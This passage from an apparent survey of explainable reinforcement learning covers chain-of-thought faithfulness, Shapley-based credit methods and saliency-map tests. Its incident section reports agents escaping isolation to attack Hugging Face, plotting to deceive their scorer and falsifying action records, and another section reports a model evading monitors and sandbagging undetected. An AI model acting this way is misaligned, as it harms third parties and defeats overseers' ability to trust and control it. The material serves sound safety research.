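Suppose the agent raises a pump's voltage from 2 to 4 and keeps it there. With α = 0.3, the alternative raises it to 2.6, then to 3.02, and so on towards 4. The tool simulates both versions and compares the results.

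In one example, the water in a tank first moved away from its target level, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. The simulation showed that this would have helped that tank immediately, but would have made the same problem worse in another tank and reduced the quality of control overall. A user can request this kind of contrastive explanation without knowing what a counterfactual is.

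Kim and colleagues tested the system's choice of tool on 90 questions that they generated themselves. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time, and a much smaller model 88.7%. Most errors involved requests that fit more than one tool, such as "keep the same action". Real operators may phrase their questions less clearly.

The system guards against invention mainly at the third step. The evaluator looks for code that departs from the requested policy, and the coder gets up to ten attempts. In repeated tests with ten requests for new policies, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often got stuck on the same error.

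The explainer's sentences had no comparable check, as Kim and colleagues only looked at examples. Because the explainer also receives a description of the tanks and instructions to relate its answer to them, it could give a reason that is true of the tank system but played no part in what the policy learned. Giving the explainer the plots for the wrong pump could test for this. If its account barely changed, it would be relying on the description rather than on the agent.

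### When the agent writes its own reasons

A language-model agent can put its reasons into words itself, without a separate system to describe them. Developers use reinforcement learning to train many of these models on tasks with checkable answers, and the models learn to write a long *chain of thought* before they respond. This text could be a better explanation than anything written afterwards, because it comes before the action and may help produce it.

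A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the text so far, so the text serves as working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. If it can't do the whole multiplication in one step, it needs those intermediate results, and anyone who reads them is reading part of the computation.

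On another question, the same model may compute its answer before it starts writing, and its chain of thought could then be a justification written afterward. The chain of thought could also be incomplete, if its steps affect the answer but leave out something else that affects it. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalize either fault.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls reasoning text faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually uses. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they look for signs of a mismatch.

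Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If they change 340 to 350 and the model answers 418, the model is using the written number. If it still answers 408, it may have computed the product some other way, or noticed the mistake. Rewording tests whether the answer depends on the exact phrasing rather than the meaning. These edits can show that a model uses its written reasoning, but not what that reasoning omits.

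### Adding a cue to the question

To look for omissions, researchers add a cue to the prompt that they know can affect the answer. For example, they might add that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model answers B without the cue and D with it, the cue probably made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran such a test with multiple-choice questions on three models trained to reason. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. All the reasoning models described a cue's influence much more often than the ordinary ones, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

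Even so, R1 left the cue out in 41% of these cases, and what it wrote could look like ordinary reasoning about the question. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with *reward models*, which score a model's responses, makes the responses less faithful. They caution that they measured only whether models describe the influence of cues. A model could pass this test and still omit other influences, such as a habit from training that the prompt doesn't reveal.

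*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* reports unfaithful reasoning even without artificial cues. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a different argument each time, something other than those arguments probably biases it toward "yes". Reasoning models were generally more faithful here too, but not entirely.

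Users often see only a model's final answer, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in faithfulness in open-weight models. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so one model's score on one test doesn't show how far to trust its reasoning in general.

### Inferring a motive from transcripts

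In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves it has broken into a target program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and the attack developed from their joint projects.

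METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents acted as they did. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They concluded that the agents seemed to be after information about the automated scorer rather than an answer key. Here, "after" means that this purpose fits both what the agents wrote and what they did.

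AI agents analyzed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons each one expressed. An agent could have several tags.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
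| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the tags do little to separate the two main explanations. The analysis also assigned each agent one primary motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. METR considers these two motives often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to find out how the scorer had treated them.

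The agents' situation is stronger evidence. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have added little. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Before the attack they had spent days on ways to deceive the scorer, and some had risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn more about it.

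Their belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have had trouble explaining the attack. The agents' messages and reasoning showed the mistaken belief that explained it.

### What stayed uncertain

The researchers had no time to inspect the tags carefully. The AI agents that produced them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were also copies of Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model misled the investigators, though they found no specific instance of this. So a language model was again writing the explanations, and people could check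 only a small part of what it wrote.

The chains of thought could also have omitted motives. The agents seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" This suggests they weren't writing for the scorer, but it doesn't show that their reasoning was complete. The record of their actions was less secure, since about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries for actions, although all the ones METR found were small tests.

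Some of what the agents wrote had little visible effect on what they did. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another continued but avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines. A reader who assumed the agents would act on every consideration they stated would have predicted far more restraint.

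METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just hoping to find something useful. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to cooperate with other agents might explain why they followed each other's requests. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The researchers had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't rerun it and tell it that the scorer checks only the flag. If the attack had then stopped, that would have been much better evidence that the belief about the scorer had caused the attack.

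### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

An investigation like this needs reasoning text that reveals what an agent is doing. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. *Lie to Me* distinguishes it from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

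These results come largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to hide something, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, which it says suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the idea of text as working memory, since a model that needs many written steps can't leave them out as easily. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol, but still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

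Changes in network design could further reduce how much of their reasoning models write out. Astra uses a *looped* network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

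## Whether explaining actions explains competence

An agent's competence is how well it obtains return across the situations it meets. Most methods described so far explain single actions, and researchers disagree about whether enough of these explanations would also explain why the agent does well.

The argument that they would starts from what return depends on. In an environment without chance events, the return an agent can expect from a state s is

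V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward for action a and s′ is the state it leads to. Only the policy and the environment appear in this equation. Someone who knows what the agent does in every state and how the environment responds can therefore calculate how well it does. If that person also knows why the agent takes each action, there may be nothing left to explain.

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues argued that something can determine an action without affecting the return. In their example, an agent turns left at a junction because it sees a road sign, but the route to the right is just as short. The sign explains the turn, even though the agent doesn't need it to do well.

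### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

Two years later, Beechey and colleagues calculated this for the self-driving car that follows signs showing a direction and a distance. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching its destination, with no discounting. At the first junction, both turns lead to equally short routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1. A car that picks a turn at random there has an expected return of 4.

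Agent A uses only the arrow, while Agent B can use either the arrow or the distance alone. The table shows their expected returns at the second junction.

| What the agent can see | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 9 | 9 |
| Direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

Applying the Shapley formula to these returns gives Agent A's direction a credit of 5 and its distance a credit of 0. For Agent B, each feature gets 2.5. At the first junction, all the credits for return are zero, because the return is the same whichever way the agent turns, so covering the sign can't change it. But direction still gets a credit of 0.5 there for Agent A's decision to turn right.

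The *outcome* (here the return) and *behavior* (the choice of action) are thus separate targets of explanation. Beechey and colleagues add a third, *predictions* of the outcome. Suppose an observer estimates the car's return from the sign. The car meets each junction equally often, so without the sign the best estimate is 8.5. Seeing either the right arrow or the 10 miles lowers it to 8, and the two features share the difference equally, so each gets a credit of −0.25. The next table gives the direction's credits for all three targets, using the conditional approach to hidden features, which gives the same results as Agent B here.

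| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimate of the return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow makes a right turn more likely but doesn't affect how well the car does. The arrow also lowers an observer's estimate, because it means the car has further to go.

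### Measuring the loss of return

The method for outcomes is called SVERL-P, where the P stands for performance. Its *local* version explains the return from one state:

1. Choose a set of features to hide in that state.
2. Work out how the agent would act on the remaining features, for example with the conditional approach.
3. Let the agent act this way whenever it is in that state and follow its normal policy everywhere else, then measure the return.
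4. Repeat this for every set of features and apply the Shapley formula to the returns.

For the robot on the grid, starting next to the pit, the results are as follows.

| What the robot sees at the start | Up | Right | Down | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column and row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Row only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Column only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.36 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −4.10 |

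The row's SVERL-P credit is about 10.0 and the column's about 1.4. If falling into the pit lost the agent 100 points instead of 10 and the policy stayed the same, these credits would rise to about 62 and 8, while the credits for the choice of action would stay at 0.625 and 0.125. SVERL-P therefore reflects how bad the pit is, which behavior credits miss, though a reader couldn't tell from its two numbers that there is a pit.

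The *global* version hides the features in every state, then averages the credits over the states according to how often the agent visits them. The agent may therefore go on making mistakes, whereas in the local version it can recover from one because it sees everything again once it reaches another state. Beechey and colleagues suggest using global credits to decide which parts of a road system to improve for self-driving cars. Seeing a person on the road is vital in a few states, while road markings help a little in many.

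### Credit for a value estimate

Before SVERL-P, some researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues used a small grid, Gridworld-A, to show that this doesn't explain the agent's performance. The grid is two squares wide and three high, and both squares in the top row are goals. The agent starts in either bottom square, loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching a goal. It always goes up, so its return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row.

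When the agent is in state 1, a bottom square, learning the vertical coordinate, y, lowers the best estimate of the return from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate, x, is already available. The credit for y is therefore −0.5. But the agent would go up whatever it saw, so y has no effect on its actual return, and SVERL-P gives y zero credit.

The opposite happens in tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function predicts a return of 0 in every position and every square gets zero credit. But in the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. SVERL-P gives the most credit to those two marks, since an agent that couldn't see them might lose by failing to block.

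In 2023, Beechey and colleagues wrote that explanations of the value function "do not meaningfully relate to performance or behaviour". In their later paper, they still say that these explanations don't explain performance, but they treat them as valid explanations of predictions. In Gridworld-A, for example, the −0.5 correctly reflects that an agent in the bottom row has an extra move to make.

Credits for predictions can even match what a good agent should do. In one dice game, the player may re-roll either or both of two dice. After each turn the game ends with probability 0.5, and the player earns 1 point if the dice add up to at least 10. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a credit of −0.22 for the estimated return and the 6 has 0.23. The best policy re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. In every state, a die has negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This rule doesn't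 hold at the first junction, where the arrow has negative credit but the car has nothing to correct.

### When a little information hurts

Beechey and colleagues also found that an accurate observation can reduce performance. In Gridworld-B, the agent starts in one of two neighboring squares. It should go right from the left one and up from every other square it visits. They later published the expected returns, with the agent again losing 1 point per move and earning 10 at a goal.

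| What the agent sees in its start square | Return from the left | Return from the right |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 6 | 7 |
| x only | 6 | 7 |
| y only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 6.83 |

From the left-hand square, x has a credit of 4 and y a credit of 2. From the right-hand square, the credits are 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. The credit for y is negative there because knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to go right. If it knows only that it is in the bottom row, it goes right a third of the time, since it might be in the left-hand square. With no information, it goes right only a seventh of the time, because up is the best move in most of the squares it visits. Over the whole grid, both coordinates help, with global credits of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

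Gridworld-C shows why a coordinate's effect on the probability of the best action isn't enough to measure its contribution to performance. In one state, x raises that probability more than y does, but the two coordinates contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst action more likely. In another state, x and y raise the probability of the best action equally, but y contributes more to the return. In that state, seeing x without y makes the worst action more likely.

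In a more practical example, a simulated taxi on its way to pick up a passenger does worse if it has the passenger's destination. When it has the destination but not the passenger's location, it is more likely to drive to the destination first. Once the passenger is on board, the destination becomes one of the two most important features for both the taxi's actions and its return.

In Minesweeper, the square whose clue mattered most for the agent's move also gets the most credit for the agent's return. But in one position, the two unopened squares that hide mines get negative credit. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, and their behavior credits confirmed this. In an earlier position, one of the mined squares did not get negative credit despite this tendency, because seeing that it was unopened raised the probability of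 the best move much more than the probability of opening the mine. The researchers needed explanations of the agent's actions to make sense of the credits for performance, so the two kinds of explanation can complement each other.

### Adding up explanations of actions

Averaging explanations of actions over everything the agent does is the most literal way to explain its competence, but it fails for Beechey and colleagues' behavior credits. They prove that, for any action, each feature's average credit is exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them.

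At the junctions, for example, the direction has a credit of 0.25 for turning right at the first and −0.25 for turning right at the second. These credits cancel out when averaged because they measure how far the action's probability is from its average. Credits for predictions cancel for the same reason. Credits for outcomes don't have to cancel, and the direction's are 0 and 2.5, which average 1.25. Beechey and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an average is useful.

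The proof concerns the average for one fixed action. Averaging the direction's credit for whichever turn the car takes gives 0.25, which shows that the car responds to the sign. But the average would still be 0.25 if the same two turns both led away from the car's destination. We can't tell a good driver from a bad one by how the inputs affect its actions without also knowing where the turns lead.

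Gridworld-A is another example. If the goals were below the starting squares, an agent that always went up would never reach them, but an explanation of its moves in terms of x and y would not change. To derive competence from actions, one must also explain the environment, as the equation for return implies.

### What SVERL-P leaves unexplained

SVERL-P takes the environment into account by measuring returns, but it explains only part of an agent's competence. The credits it gives to features add up to the return with all features visible minus the return with none. In Gridworld-A that difference is 8 − 8 = 0, so SVERL-P explains none of the agent's return, even though 8 is the best possible. The agent does well because it has learned to go up, and it still goes up when its coordinates are hidden.

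Rachum and colleagues note that SVERL-P measures only how useful a feature is for making good decisions. It can therefore assign zero credit to a feature that strongly affects what happens, if knowing the feature's value wouldn't improve any decision.

Even when SVERL-P identifies the right information, it doesn't show how the agent uses it. In Minesweeper, one agent might work out where the mine is, while another might have learned the right move for each arrangement of numbers. If both agents acted in the same way in every state, SVERL-P would give them identical credits under the conditional approach, since it averages over their actions regardless of how they choose them.

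The taxi results show how easily people can explain a result with a mechanism that the data don't establish. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that the y coordinate contributed much more than the x coordinate to the return while the taxi was on its way to the passenger. They explained that a taxi with access to x but not y was more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a 10-point penalty. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that x contributes more. They say the earlier reasoning wasn't entirely incorrect, but it seemed plausible even though the result it explained was wrong.

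The credits also depend on how researchers model missing information, as the different results for Agents A and B at the second junction show. A feature's credit doesn't show what would happen if a sensor broke, because the conditional approach assumes that the agent would act on the average of its usual choices. A real network would receive a false reading or none, and might do something else.

Finally, the evidence comes from small environments. Even in Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues had to estimate the returns by simulation. FastSVERL, the faster method, trains a network to predict the return for any state and set of hidden features. Beechey and Şimşek checked its outcome credits against exact ones in their small version of Mastermind, but their tests with billions of states covered only behavior credits.

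### A behavior in place of the return

An engineer may want to explain a specific behavior, such as a car's tendency to crash or tailgate, rather than an agent's whole performance. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods by replacing the return, or the probability of a single action, with a behavior measure m. This measure scores how strongly each policy shows the behavior.

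- **SVERL-P** would divide credit for m among the features. In their invented example, the distance to the vehicle ahead contributes +0.23 to a behavior and relative speed contributes −0.11.
- **COUNTERPOL**, which searches for the smallest change to a policy that reaches a target return, would search for the smallest change that brings m to a chosen level. The answer might be that a car would crash less if it slowed down more often behind a nearby vehicle.
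- **Data attribution** would score each training record by whether it pushed m up or down. Adding up the scores for each round could show when a behavior emerged during training.

Rachum and colleagues have not implemented any of these adaptations. They expect the new version of COUNTERPOL to be simpler, because computing m doesn't require simulated driving. It would still need states in which to compare the new policy with the old one, but these could come from recordings of the old policy. Data attribution would still have the weakness of measuring a record's effect only within that record's training round.

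The adapted SVERL-P is directly relevant to the dispute because in many cases it would add up explanations of single actions. Suppose a measure of tailgating averages the probability of not slowing down over two recorded situations, and the distance to the car ahead has a credit of 0.1 for that probability in one situation and 0.5 in the other. By the linearity axiom, the distance's credit for the measure is the average of the two, 0.3. Averaging works here because the situations are fixed. It would not work for return, because each action affects which states the agent meets next.

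However, the proof that credits average to zero creates a problem for this adaptation. Suppose the music recommender's operators want to know why it plays "The Final Countdown" too often, so they average the probability of playing it over a representative sample of queries. Under the conditional approach, hiding features doesn't change this average, so every feature gets zero credit. The operators would get a useful answer only from a narrower sample, such as queries that mention the 1980s, but to choose one they would already need some idea of the cause.

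### What other explanations say about competence

Explanations that cite expected consequences include the return but take most of the agent's competence for granted. The robot's value of 7.29 for going up is calculated on the assumption that it will then go right twice and down. That calculation explains why up is better than right for a robot that can complete the detour, but not how the robot can complete it. A list of expected rewards at each step has the same limitation, although it shows what the agent must still do to earn them.

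Readable policies give the best support to the view that explanations of individual actions together explain competence. With the robot's five-node tree and a map of the grid, a person can follow the robot from the start to the charger and see that it always gets there. Bastani and colleagues similarly used a computer to prove that their corrected tree for toy Pong never misses the ball from a range of starting positions. The proof required a model of the game as well as the tree. Such a proof shows that an agent succeeds, but a person who reads it may still not understand the strategy.

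Summaries of an agent's behavior provide evidence that it is competent but don't explain why. Clips of critical moments can help people pick the stronger of two agents, but people can do this without knowing why that agent is stronger.

The study of Sokoban by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to explaining how an agent achieves its results. It describes how the network extends and prunes routes across many levels, rather than explaining a single move. The researchers used this account to explain why the agent failed on large zig-zag levels and to identify which weights to strengthen so that it could solve larger ones. They could not have identified those weights from credit assigned for the return or a list of the agent's reasons for each move. But their account is incomplete and covers only one network design in one game.

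### Mapping what an agent can do

Some researchers try to describe the extent of an agent's competence before explaining it. Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, search the agent's recorded experience for situations that may reveal its strengths and limitations, such as those it rarely meets and those in which its choice of action is uncertain. These signs need checking against the return. For example, a car that turned left half the time at the first junction would look uncertain but perform no worse.

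*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method for listing what an agent can do. A person supplies the terms for describing capabilities, and an algorithm tests the agent in a simulator to find when each capability applies and what it achieves. For a delivery robot, an entry might be that it can put a parcel on a desk if the door is open. The method is designed for settings without chance events in which the agent can observe the whole state.

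A list like this shows an operator where the robot is useful, which a set of explained actions may not. But it doesn't explain the robot's limits. If the robot can't deliver through a closed door, it might be unable to turn the handle, or it might never have encountered a closed door in training.

### A test for both sides

An explanation of competence should help predict how well the agent will do when its situation changes. Researchers could test this by explaining several agents in their training environments, then moving the coin in CoinRun, enlarging the levels in Sokoban or covering a sensor, and comparing the new returns with what each explanation implied. They would have to write down their predictions beforehand because, as the taxi example shows, it is easy to find a reason for a result afterwards.

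If explanations of single actions, together with a description of the environment, predicted the changes as well as any other explanation, we would have little need for a separate explanation of competence. If they failed where an explanation of the mechanism or an assignment of credit for the return succeeded, they would leave out part of why the agent does well.

Agents A and B provide a simple version of this test. They drive identically until something covers the arrow on a sign. Credits for behavior distinguish the two agents at both junctions, but we also need the map to predict that Agent A would lose an average of 5 points at the second junction and none at the first if the arrow were covered.

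## Whether an explanation is true of the agent

An explanation can predict an agent's moves and still be wrong about how the agent chooses them. "I go up when the pit is on my right" fits everything the grid robot does, but the robot observes only its row and column, not the pit. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

One side holds that an explanation must match the agent's real decision process, because people rely on it in untested situations. If someone moves the pit to the middle of the top row, a person who believes the sentence expects the robot to stop going up, but it goes up as before, turns right and falls in. A convincing but false explanation can do more harm than no explanation, because it gives people no reason to keep looking. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, warn that relying too heavily on human ratings rewards persuasiveness, because people tend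 to favor simple explanations.

The other side replies that nobody can use a complete account of a network, so every explanation leaves something out, and what it leaves out should depend on its purpose. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls explanation a fundamentally human process and says researchers should judge it by what people can do with it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks.

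A case from the game company NetEase supports this view. Bots in one of its fighting games attacked twice before using a special move, where an expert would attack once. Xiong and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to imitate the bot and computed Shapley values for the trees. The main factor against the special move was that the game listed it as unavailable. This was a programming error, and after engineers corrected it, the bots learned the expert sequence. The explanation described the trees rather than the bot's network, but it correctly identified the input that mattered.

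*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines robot policies that write out their reasoning and distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. Researchers can assess *behavioral* faithfulness by observing what the policy writes and does. *Mechanistic* faithfulness requires that the stated reasoning produce the action, so researchers must intervene on that reasoning to test it.

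### Turning saliency maps into predictions

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Every claim treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was just more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test. For example, one paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

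Atrey and colleagues rewrote such claims in a form that an experiment could contradict: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize something, which leads to a particular behavior. They then changed the game using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of each object. Unlike blurring, moving an object changes the game itself, which then draws the new screen. They trained agents on two games and tested three claims with three types of saliency map.

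In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moves. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

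In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards changed, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

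**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or farther away, the correlation was −0.03. It was also close to zero for the other four enemies.

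Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't explain behavior by themselves. Their results count more against the claims than against the maps. In the tunnel and enemy tests, they measured how the map changed, not how the agent moved. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on one side of the screen would produce a similarly lopsided map, and the map would be correct. In the score test, the agent did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map didn't show how much each change would hurt performance. The researchers describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, so these results don't show how often such claims fail.

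### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A more basic fault is that a saliency map may barely depend on what the network has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested for this by replacing an agent's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each layer they drew a new map and compared it with the original. If the map reflects what the agent learned, it should change greatly. They tested five methods on four games, using 1,000 states from each game.

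Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Its maps changed relatively little when the output layer became random, although that layer affects the decision most directly. This happened because the formula adds up changes across all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black patches made little difference.

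A map can pass this test because it depends on the weights, yet still mark the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they hid the whole screen and revealed 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is good, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly.

The scores depended on how the test hid pixels. On Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA, which focuses on the chosen action, scored 1.70 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the hidden pixels had random colors, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than the −0.22 for random maps. A version of SARFA that used noise to make its maps scored 1.12 with random colors, but with black pixels it scored about the same as random maps. A high score may therefore mean only that the map and the test hide pixels in similar ways.

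The best method also depended on what the researchers wanted to explain. SARFA was best at finding pixels that affect the advantage of the chosen action. Covering squares of the screen with a single color was better at finding pixels that affect the agent's estimate of its overall prospects. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score, which is a good guide to those prospects.

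### Questions that Shapley values can't answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what people can infer from Shapley values and similar credits. Suppose three cars observe only the gap to the vehicle ahead, which is 10, 20, 30 or 40 meters with equal probability. The table gives each car's probability of slowing down at each gap. Because the gap is the only feature, its credit is the probability of slowing down at the current gap minus the average over the four gaps.

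| | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | Average | Credit at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Cars 1 and 2 both have a credit of 0, but Car 1 ignores the gap, while Car 2 reacts strongly if the gap shrinks from 20 meters to 10. Car 3 acts exactly like Car 1 from 10 to 30 meters but has a different credit. The credit at 20 meters depends on what the car does at 40, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how the car reacts to a small change in the gap.

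The theorem applies to methods that are *complete*, meaning that the credits add up to the output minus its average (the efficiency axiom), and *linear*. Suppose a user has to decide from a feature's credit alone whether a network behaves in one way or another near the current input. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of recognizing the first behavior and *specificity* the probability of recognizing the second, each for the network on which the user does worst. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

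sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof generalizes the example by showing that if a network is flexible enough, its behavior far from the current input can give the feature any amount of credit without changing its behavior nearby.

This is a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the credits whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. The Shapley values from SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of these networks were reinforcement learning agents.

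Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the credits measure something different. Car 2's credit of 0 correctly indicates that a gap of 20 meters leaves its probability of slowing down at the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers state which version of the Shapley value they compute, because the versions look alike but measure different things. *Null importance* (2026) also stresses that what a zero means depends entirely on the quantity being divided.

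The theorem also has exceptions. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues define it, requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. Conditional Shapley values break this rule when features are correlated, as when they credited a distance that the self-driving car ignored. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover them, but crediting an ignored feature still misleads anyone who wants to know what the car responds to. For strongly correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves separately that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

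For questions about small changes to the input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the network. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the input shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input.

### Copies that agree in the wrong places

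A surrogate's fidelity score, as used in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), measures how often its actions match the agent's, so the score depends on which states researchers compare. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, tests its decision trees on 20,000 recorded decisions held out from training.

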